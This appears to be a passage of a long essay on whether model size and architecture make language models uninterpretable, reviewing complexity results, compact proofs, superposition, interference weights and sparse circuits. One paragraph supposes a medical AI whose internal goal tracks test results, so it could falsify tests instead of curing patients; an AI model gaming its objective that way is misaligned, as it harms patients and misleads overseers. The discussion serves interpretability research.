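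A model's size doesn't affect whether people understand its learning rule, because the same few pages of code can set a thousand weights or a trillion. Lipton asks for guarantees about training as well as readable code. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning will work on a new problem. Even a complete theory of training might reveal little about a particular model. For example, a proof that a program finds the best linear model of house prices does not show how much a garden adds to the predicted price.

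The remaining sense of interpretability is being able to answer a particular question about the model. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* that a model's interpretability seems closely related to the ability to answer questions about it. The answer has to be faithful, meaning it describes the computation the model actually performs. Lipton observes that people often explain their decisions without revealing how their brains reached them, and a chatbot's account of its reasoning may have the same defect. How hard it is to answer faithfully depends on the question as well as the model, so the model's size alone cannot determine it.

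### Large but readable, small but baffling

The list of a million invented birthplaces from the previous section has no pattern, so nobody can summarise it and hardly anyone could memorise it, but each row is easy to understand. If the names are in alphabetical order, a person can find any one of them in about 20 comparisons, and a computer can count the people born in a particular town by going through the list once. Doubling the list doubles the work of counting but adds only one comparison to the search. So ordinary questions about a model can take little work to answer even when the model is impossible to compress. This refutes premise 3 as a claim about size in general.

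Producing human text, including conversation, takes more than looking up independent facts. In the 2023 forum debate about matrices, one commenter imagined a huge team of skilled programmers writing a version of ChatGPT by hand, in neat and well-commented Python. The program runs a chess engine when a user wants to play chess, uses a symbolic algebra package for algebra, and has code that checks rhymes and counts syllables for poetry. It also has a giant list of facts, which includes the line "Penguins Live In Antarctica". If someone changes that line to say Canada, penguins appear in the program's poems about Canada and no longer in those about Antarctica. When a user asks what native Canadians traditionally ate, the program then says they probably ate penguin, but adds that it knows of no documented examples.

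If the program had to contain the 11 gigabytes of structure estimated earlier for a trillion tokens of text, it would be 220 million lines long at 50 bytes per line. Readable code would need more lines, because it is much less dense than compressed data. A thousand people who each read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would finish 220 million lines in about eleven weeks. None of them would know the whole program, but together they could explain what each part does, and one engineer could find the line about penguins with a text search.

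Nobody has built such a program, and the thought experiment assumes that knowledge can be divided into separate facts, one per line. The commenter briefly raised this doubt by asking whether the program might detect that the edited line was inconsistent with its other facts. Thousands of other lines might bear on where penguins live, including those about sea ice, leopard seals and the history of exploration. To predict the program's behavior after the edit, an engineer would then have to work out how all these lines interact.

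Interactions between its parts can make even a tiny program hard to understand. The Collatz rule takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating the rule takes 7 to 1 in 16 steps, but 27 needs 111 steps and climbs above 9,000 on the way. Anyone can remember the rule, read its parts and carry it out, but no one has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1. The participant in the 2025 discussion who drew the comparison with computer security gave this example, and wanted engineers to restrict their methods so that they never produce a program containing a problem like this.

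### What the labels contribute

Much of the clarity of the hand-written ChatGPT comes from its comments and variable names, which have no effect on what the program does. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, makes a similar point about causal diagrams. In his example, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret because its variables have familiar names. If someone replaces the names with random strings, the mathematics stays the same, but a reader can no longer tell what the model is about. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

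Wentworth argues that interpretability consists in connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. A label does not establish that connection, so someone still has to check that a node called "tree" responds reliably to trees, as they would for a unit in a neural network. The imagined ChatGPT would need the same kind of check if an algorithm generated its code, as the commenter hoped one might, because the comments in its code could be wrong.

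Steven Byrnes replied that Wentworth's title was too strong. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the network is obviously less interpretable. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice, and Byrnes expects that probabilistic models would also have billions of unlabelled nodes if anyone scaled them up to general intelligence.

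His reply shows where size does matter. There are only 120 ways to match five nodes with five candidate meanings, so a person could try them all. With 20 nodes and 20 meanings there are more than two billion billion, so a person would have to identify the nodes a few at a time. That works when they can tell what a node means from its behaviour without considering most of the others.

Accurate labels might still leave a very large model hard to trust. One commenter imagined converting a deep network into a diagram of a billion nodes, each with a good description a few paragraphs long. The commenter guessed that if 1,000 units of difficulty separate current models from ones that people could safely trust with critical decisions, the diagram would remove between one and five. That guess is about trusting the model as a whole. The descriptions would greatly help someone with one specific question,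 because a computer can search them.

### Readable goals and unreadable knowledge

People may need to read only a system's goals, as participants in both forum debates suggested. One took the idea from AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI predicts the future by weighing all the programs that could have produced its observations, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In this design, the predictor can be as complicated as the world requires while the goal stays simple. The participant hoped that researchers would find a similar division inside trained networks and replace the learned goals with readable ones. Another wanted designers to build separate parts for knowledge, goals and the choice of actions, and criticised giant transformers for lacking these divisions in their architecture.

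If this worked, premise 3 could be true of a system's knowledge without mattering much for safety. The objection from the 2025 discussion was that goals refer to things that the unreadable part represents. This objection doesn't apply to AIXI's goal, which concerns only a number that arrives through an input channel, but it does apply to a goal such as keeping patients healthy. An engineer might discover that the system's goal is to keep quantity 4,017 high. That description is short and exact, but it means nothing until someone finds out what quantity 4,017 tracks. If it tracks good test results rather than health, the system could achieve its goal just as well by falsifying the tests as by curing the patients.

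I think the objection shows that goals are not automatically readable, but interpreting one is still easier than interpreting the whole system. A researcher who wants to interpret this goal has to understand quantity 4,017 and whatever determines it, but can ignore most of what the system knows about tyres or medieval trade. How much work this saves depends on how closely the concept is tied to others, and health is tied to many. The researcher also needs to know how the quantity behaves in untested situations. A model trained only to predict text presents a further problem, because nothing in its training requires it to keep goals in a separate place.

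### The cost of answering a question

Computer scientists usually describe how hard a question is to answer by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the object being asked about. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to models that take a list of yes-or-no features and return a yes or a no. For a given question, they call one kind of model more interpretable than another if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first kind.

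One of their questions asks for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Suppose a bank uses a small decision tree for loan applications:

- If the applicant has a stable job, the tree asks whether they have repaid an earlier loan. It accepts those who have and rejects the others.
- If the applicant has no stable job, the tree asks whether they own a house. It accepts those who do and rejects the others.

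The tree rejects an applicant with no job, no earlier loan and no house. To find the fewest changes that would get the applicant accepted, a program starts at the ends of the tree and works backwards. At the house question, one change leads to acceptance, and the same is true at the earlier loan question. At the top, keeping the job answer leads to the house question, for a total of one change, while changing it leads to the loan question, for a total of two. The smallest change is therefore to own a house. This method visits each question once, so a tree with a million questions takes roughly a million small steps.

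The question is also easy to answer for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The program starts by changing the features that contribute most to the current decision. In a multilayer perceptron, the features pass through intermediate units, and the effect of changing one feature can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete for these networks. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed change alters the decision, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly find such a change for every network. Trying every set of 10 changes among 100 features would require running the network about 17 trillion times.

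Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results for four questions. The decision diagrams are a generalisation of decision trees in which branches can rejoin.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most *k* changes reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
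| Do some *k* or fewer features settle it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no polynomial method is known, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. Multilayer perceptrons are never the easiest of the three kinds of model, but how the other two rank depends on the question. Finding a small set of decisive features is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

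The table shows that architecture affects how much computation an answer takes, but this doesn't refute the floor claim. The table measures computation relative to the size of each model, whereas the floor claim is about models that encode the same subject. A decision tree equivalent to a network can be exponentially larger than the network, and a fast method is little help on a tree that size. Even for a perceptron, as Arenas and colleagues note, no polynomial-time method can always produce an equivalent decision tree unless P = NP, which would make every NP-complete problem solvable in polynomial time.

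Arenas and colleagues also designed a logical language for asking questions about models, such as whether a bank's model would accept any married applicant without children. They found a simple question in this language that is intractable even for decision trees. However, any fixed question takes polynomial time to answer on ordered decision diagrams that test every feature on every path and use each feature at only a limited number of nodes. This supports the proposal to restrict how engineers construct programs, at least for these small models, because restricting a model's form makes a whole family of questions tractable.

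The results for finding circuits are less encouraging. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines the problem of finding the smallest part of a multilayer perceptron that gives the same output as the whole, either on one input or on every input. Both versions are NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, they remain intractable even when the circuit is small and the network has few inputs and outputs. The paper reports that approximate answers are infeasible too.

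These results concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues prove theirs by building networks in which finding the circuit would solve a hard problem about graphs, and networks trained on real data may be easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case among the limitations of their work, and do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. Complexity theory does establish that a model's size is a poor guide to how much computation is needed to answer questions about it, because a modest network can require more than an enormous tree.

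### The length of a proof

An explanation of the whole model is measured differently. Researchers who understand how a model works should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea experimentally in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, or a higher guaranteed accuracy for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

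The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, the component that determines which positions to read from. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. If the inputs are 20, 31, 47 and 50, the 50 receives about 40 times as much attention as the 47, so the network outputs 50.

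The most expensive proof runs the network on all 17 million possible inputs and requires no understanding. A cheaper proof uses the fact that, in a network of this form, it is enough to check simplified inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Proofs that are cheaper still avoid checking all such triples and depend on details of the mechanism, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being read. The researchers tried 102 strategies, including these:

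| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all triples | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Checking simplified inputs cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee falls because it must hold even if whatever the proof leaves unexplained behaves as badly as possible. Among proofs that replaced the attention scores with a simple approximation, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the approximation fitted better, so a more faithful explanation tended to give a higher guarantee at the same proof length.

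Small errors are the main obstacle. In a working network they may largely cancel out, but a proof must allow for the possibility that they all add up, unless it shows why they don't. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists for why errors don't build up. If so, a complete account of a network may have to be long even when the network's task is as simple as finding the largest of four numbers.

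Nobody has yet scaled the method to a full language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network with one shared list of features. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The proofs gave meaningful guarantees for individual layers of one type but none for the whole model, partly because several features act on the same unit and their combined effect is hard to bound. A penalty on such interactions raised the largest feature's average share of a unit's activity from 30 to 60 per cent and barely reduced the accuracy of the crosscoder's description. The interactions therefore came partly from how the crosscoder had divided up the network.

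### The version of premise 3 that survives

A complete account of a model lets a reader work out all its predictions, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest description of those predictions. If predicting human text well requires billions of bits, every complete account of a good model is billions of bits long, which is more than a person can hold in mind. This version of premise 3 holds for every architecture.

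A single question about the model can still take little work to answer, as the million birthplaces show. The amount of work depends on how many parts of the model affect the answer and how those parts interact, and a designer may be able to influence both. The floor claim applies to single questions only if, in any encoding of human text, the questions people care about involve a large part of the model at once.

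Interpreting a model is more plausible for some questions than for others. Explaining why it placed penguins in Antarctica on one occasion might involve only a few of its parts. The question of whether it would ever deceive its users covers every possible conversation, just as the Collatz problem covers every starting number, and searching through the model's facts would not settle it.

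## Difficulty that the network adds to its subject

The way a network encodes what it has learned partly determines how many of its parts affect an answer and how those parts interact. The commenter under 1a3orn's post who blamed superposition and other messy representations admitted having no rigorous argument, and 1a3orn conceded that the post said too little about concrete difficulties. Researchers have since measured some of these difficulties.

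### Five features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. The encoding would be easiest to read if each feature had its own number. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has numbers, so each feature corresponds to a direction instead, and the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and has to record whether a text is French, about cookery, legal, poetic or computer code. Draw the five features, in that order, as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart. To record a feature, the network sets its two numbers to the coordinates of the arrow's tip, and if several features are present it adds their arrows together. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two numbers by the coordinates of that feature's arrow and adds the results.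 When a single feature is present, this gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. A text that is only about cookery gives these readings:

- 1 for cookery
- cos 72° = 0.31 for French and legal, the two neighbours
- cos 144° = −0.81 for poetry and code

The negative readings do no harm here, because a ReLU turns them into zeros. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) therefore counts positive overlaps as the harmful ones and studies how they produce false readings. The network can also remove the 0.31 by subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU, then multiplying what is left by 1.45. Cookery now reads 1 and everything else reads 0, so two numbers have recorded one of five features without error.

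Errors appear when two features occur together. A French legal text gives readings of only 0.19 each for French and legal, but 0.62 for cookery, whose arrow lies between the other two. After the subtraction, the network detects neither French nor legal, and its output shows a weak trace of cookery, which is absent from the text.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. The obvious alternative is to give two features a number each and guess the average for the other three. If each feature is present or absent independently of the others, the squared errors, added up over all five features, have these averages:

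| How often each feature occurs | Two features stored separately | All five in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 text in 2 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 1 text in 10 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 text in 100 | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

Separate storage is better when features are common, because overlaps then cause constant errors. Overlapping is better for rare features, since two of them coincide in only about one text in a thousand, while one of the three features that separate storage ignores appears in about three texts in a hundred. The two methods do equally well when each feature appears in about one text in four.

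Trained networks make the same switch. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were dense (usually present), the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse enough, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The paper warns that such neat shapes may be partly peculiar to the toy model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

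The subject matter and the architecture together cause superposition. Human text contains an enormous number of features, almost all of them absent from any given page, and the architecture has far fewer dimensions. A designer could in principle provide a dimension for every feature, but a single matrix between two layers of a million dimensions each would have a trillion entries. Superposition also causes much less interference in a wide layer than in the example. In 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01, so even 100 features present at once would disturb the reading of another by only about 0.09.

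Some of the overlap is useful, however. The table assumed that features occur independently, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied features that tend to occur together. The networks in that study arranged such features so that the overlaps reinforced correct readings. If French texts were often about cookery, for example, a reading of 0.31 for cookery in a French text would be weak evidence of cookery and not just an error. These arrangements were more common in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and they produced clusters of related meanings and circles like those in real language models.

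*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, and gives the example of a network that represents "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. Listing these as five independent directions loses the information that they belong to two different games. Some of the geometry therefore encodes the subject, and only the incidental interference is clearly difficulty that the network adds.

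### Connections that serve no purpose

Even researchers who knew every feature in a network and its direction would have trouble interpreting the connections between features. In the two-number layer, a later unit that should respond only to cookery has to read along the cookery arrow, so it also receives 0.31 of any signal for French or legal. Researchers call the strength of such a connection between two features a virtual weight, because it is a product of the network's matrices and not an entry in any of them. Virtual weights that are useless or make predictions worse are called interference weights. They exist because the features have to pass through a layer with too few dimensions.

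Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on English text and computer code. They replaced the layer's hard-to-read units with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the first using more units, few of them active at a time. They then calculated the virtual weights between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens, and found about 331 million, over a hundred times the number of weights in the original network.

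The researchers estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's predictions and, for samples of the weights, measured how removing each one changed the loss. One example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the tokenizer splits so that the last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths through the network nearly always cancel it, and its effect is about a thousandth as large as those of the most influential connections from "IN".

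A second example is a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. It has a small direct weight for line breaks and strongly negative weights for spaces and similar tokens, which together distinguish line breaks from other tokens. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, but position reaches the feature by two paths, one direct and one through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. A reader who started with the largest numbers would get both examples wrong, and would conclude here that the feature tracks position. Starting with the largest weights works well in other cases. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text go to pieces of Chinese characters.

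Deleting the 70 per cent of the network's virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. These weights add difficulty that the subject does not require, since removing them barely changes the predictions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a still clearer case in an earlier toy model of interference weights. Using a learned ranking of the weights to delete enough of the harmful ones left a network with a lower loss than the original.

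But Turner and colleagues did not end up with a readable model. In a random sample of virtual weights, 48 per cent helped on average, and tens of per cent still did after the researchers excluded those whose effect might have been chance. That leaves tens of millions of useful connections in a network that began with 2.9 million weights. Keeping only enough connections to preserve 90 per cent of the total benefit still leaves about 8 million, or 2.4 per cent of all virtual weights. The researchers suspect that their choice of units is to blame. The network might, for instance, treat tokens by language or part of speech, in which case a few connections between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Removing interference was not enough to eliminate the density, and the result doesn't show how much of what remains is required by the subject.

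### Simple tasks

The difficulty that a network adds is hard to measure in language models, because nobody knows how much difficulty comes from language itself. For some other tasks, the subject contributes almost none. If nearly all of the difficulty came from the subject, as 1a3orn supposed, networks trained on those tasks should be easy to interpret.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with roughly 226,000 weights that had learned modular addition. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A programmer would write this in one short line of code, but the network learned to do it using trigonometry.

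Its method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for the sine. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but 3 is only 30 degrees away and scores 0.87. With 113 positions the nearest rival would score 0.998. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation with hands that turn at other speeds. If each step on the 12-hour clock moves a second hand by 150 degrees, 3 scores −0.87 on that hand. Over the two hands together, 2 scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1. The network in the study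 used five speeds, and the formula accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores.

This partly supports the floor claim, because a simple subject did yield a network with a short explanation. But the explanation is much longer than the task requires, and finding it took a substantial research project. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024) reports that large language models also use circular representations for modular addition, so the finding isn't confined to tiny networks.

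Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and found two main algorithms for the task. Some networks used the clock method. Others averaged the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and recovered the answer from that point's direction. This "pizza" method does not require multiplying the sines and cosines of one number by those of the other. It works poorly when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their average is then near the centre and its direction is hard to read. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 3 average to exactly the centre, so that hand gives no information and the network has to rely on hands with other speeds.

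The architecture affected which algorithm a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention learned the clock, while networks whose attention gave every position equal weight learned the pizza. As the researchers varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, the algorithm it learned changed abruptly. Some networks ran several imperfect algorithms side by side. A summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research, describes similar variety in an even simpler task, adding up the absolute values of a list of numbers. The researchers trained one network to generate the weights of many tiny ones, which solved the task in several previously unknown ways. The subject therefore does not determine which computation a reader has to work out, even when every network gets the answers right.

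### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has published *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of networks that are much smaller still. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers one at a time and then report the position of the second largest.

ARC's standard for understanding a network is unusually strict. An explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. To judge the estimate, the researchers count how many bits of surprise it leaves or relies on. A check that was equally likely to come out the other way adds one bit. They call the understanding full if the total is no larger than the number of bits that training had to fix to produce such a good network.

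The smallest network of this kind takes two numbers as input. Its output depends on a weighted difference between them, with different weights in different regions of the input plane. To explain the network's accuracy, ARC checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights, which took 14 bits, and which number counted for more in each of four regions, which took 4. In two other regions the numbers had to count almost equally, to within one part in 2,048, and checking this took 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about how much training had to determine, and the analysis predicts an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

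Checking every region separately stops working as the list gets longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially. These are the results for the three networks that ARC describes in detail:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of a network built by hand | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
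| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Incomplete |

In the 432-weight network, ARC explained 5 of the 16 internal units. One holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others hold related quantities, such as the largest number when one particular recent entry is left out. These quantities are useful for this task because comparing them can reveal where the largest number is and what the second largest is. In the list 3, 8, 5, for example, leaving out the 8 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out either of the others gives 8. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC has not matched them to any such quantity. The small errors in the approximations also matter more in the more complicated units. People who read the post have since described several more units. One reader fit the activity of four units almost perfectly using the two largest numbers so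 far and the time since the largest appeared, but this fit doesn't explain how the weights produce that activity.

ARC says it would be a major research breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random samples. The network takes up less than two kilobytes, and a child can learn its subject in a minute.

The hand-built networks are the strongest evidence here that the difficulty does not come from the subject. In the ten-number case, ARC's researchers designed a network with 22 internal units that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is more accurate than the trained network, and its designers know what its units are for. The trained network has only 16 units, which may be part of the reason it is hard to interpret, but a network that people understand can do the same task.

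These experiments can't show what share of the difficulty the network adds in a language model. When the subject requires almost nothing, nearly all of the difficulty must come from the network, even if the amount is small. A model of human text has to hold billions of bits of structure, and the network might add a little to that or several times as much. ARC's standard also requires explaining every source of error, which someone with a single question about a model may not need.

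### Sparse circuits in ordinary language models

Some recent evidence suggests that, for single questions, the network adds less difficulty than many researchers assumed. They had generally believed that a language model's individual units, its neurons, were too entangled to use as the parts of an explanation, so many used sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model with 8 billion weights.

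The first task was agreement between subject and verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activity. The preference was almost intact when they kept about 200 neurons, and it almost vanished when they fixed only those 200. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons of this kind. Circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's features were no smaller.

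Earlier comparisons were less favourable to neurons for two reasons. They measured each layer's output after a matrix had mixed its neurons together, and using the neurons' activity before that mixing made circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also used a noisier method for estimating each neuron's influence. So some of the network's apparent disorder came from the tools used to study it, not from the subject or the architecture.

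A second task required two steps of reasoning, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. On this question, automatic tracing picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, among them "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activity of one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

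This is impressive for a model that nobody designed to be readable, but the result is more limited than the word "sparse" might suggest. The diagram of the Dallas example leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. One of the neurons in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", which describes a word ending rather than a concept of Austin. There are also far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons in the agreement task, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections between them to preserve just over 80 per cent of the model's preference. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

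A small circuit for each behaviour doesn't imply a small total, because each circuit explains only one kind of sentence and the same neuron can play different roles in many circuits. The study also doesn't show that the architecture is irrelevant. Arora and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that newer designs may have made the neuron layers sparser. If so, ordinary engineering choices have already removed some of the added difficulty.

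### What the floor claim concedes

All of these results are consistent with the floor claim, which only sets a minimum difficulty. An opaque network for finding the second-largest number doesn't contradict it, just as a badly written program doesn't prove that its task was complicated.

The reply is correct, but it gives up the most natural argument for a high floor, which is that GPT-4 is hard to interpret because its subject is complicated. Networks with a few hundred weights and trivial subjects are also hard to interpret, so opacity alone is little evidence of where the floor is. 1a3orn's stronger claim, that deep learning adds almost nothing to the difficulty, is false for these small networks and has no direct support for large ones. To find out how much difficulty a language model's subject requires, researchers have to reduce the difficulty the network adds, as some training methods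 now do, and see how much remains at the same loss.

The reply also leaves open how large the model may be. The floor claim is meant to hold for every architecture, including one wide enough to give each feature its own dimension, so difficulty from superposition counts as added by the network. But a model of human text that wide would be too large to build. A defender could restate the claim for models of a given size. If the subject has more features than such a model has dimensions, the features must overlap unless the model drops some of them and accepts a higher loss. This version is more realistic, but the minimum difficulty then depends on the model's size as well as the subject, and a larger model would lower it.

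## Making a language model readable by design, and the cost in loss

Researchers have run several versions of the direct test of premise 4. They put one network under a constraint meant to make it readable, then check how much easier it is to explain than an ordinary network with equal loss. Most of the models tested are small.

### A transformer with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) addressed the dense connections that one commenter under 1a3orn's post had blamed. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They let all the weights be nonzero at first and lowered the permitted number gradually, usually over the first half of training.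 In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Researchers call ordinary networks, which have no such limit, dense.

Gao and colleagues deliberately left one table dense. For every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, it records how much the first raises the score of the second as the next token. The table has about 4 million entries, but they all mean the same kind of thing, so a person can look up any one of them. The table lowers the loss, and the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

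To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks by hand, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, and the correct choice depends on whether the program earlier made the variable a set or a string.

They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do each task. In their diagrams, a node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A pruning program learns which nodes to delete by weighing the loss on the task against the number of nodes it keeps. It fixes every deleted node at its average value over the training text (mean ablation), so the node no longer reacts to the input. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer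 a probability of roughly 86 per cent.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a comparable loss on the training text. Deleting only the circuit made the model do the tasks badly. The sparse and dense models seem to have learned much the same subject matter. They predicted the same tokens well and the same tokens badly, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random weights.

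### How the network closes a string

The clearest circuit determines how to close a string. It uses one attention head, which computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position. Where the query and a key match strongly, the head copies a third quantity, the value, from that earlier position. Suppose the program so far contains `print("hello`. The network closes the string as follows.

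1. In the first layer that transforms each position separately, one neuron becomes positive whenever the token is an opening bracket with a quotation mark of either kind. It detects that a string has opened. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the place where the string opened and copies the type of quotation mark from there.
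3. A positive value raises the score of the double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's key and value channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues therefore think that someone could have found the circuit by following edges, without having the task in mind. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

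A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs two if the average is high enough. Averaging weakens the signal in longer lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tested the full, unpruned network on long lists, it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

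The bracket circuit is harder to isolate, however. Its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out parts that have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took roughly a researcher-day each.

### The trade-off between loss and circuit size

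Allowing fewer nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights the same makes a model's circuits smaller but raises its loss. Plotting circuit size against loss gives a curve, and the level of sparsity determines where on it the model falls.

Making the model larger improves the whole tradeoff curve between loss and circuit size. If the network grows wider while the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, both the loss and the circuits shrink. The wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each node has fewer of them. This is how a sparse model can match a dense model's loss and still have smaller circuits.

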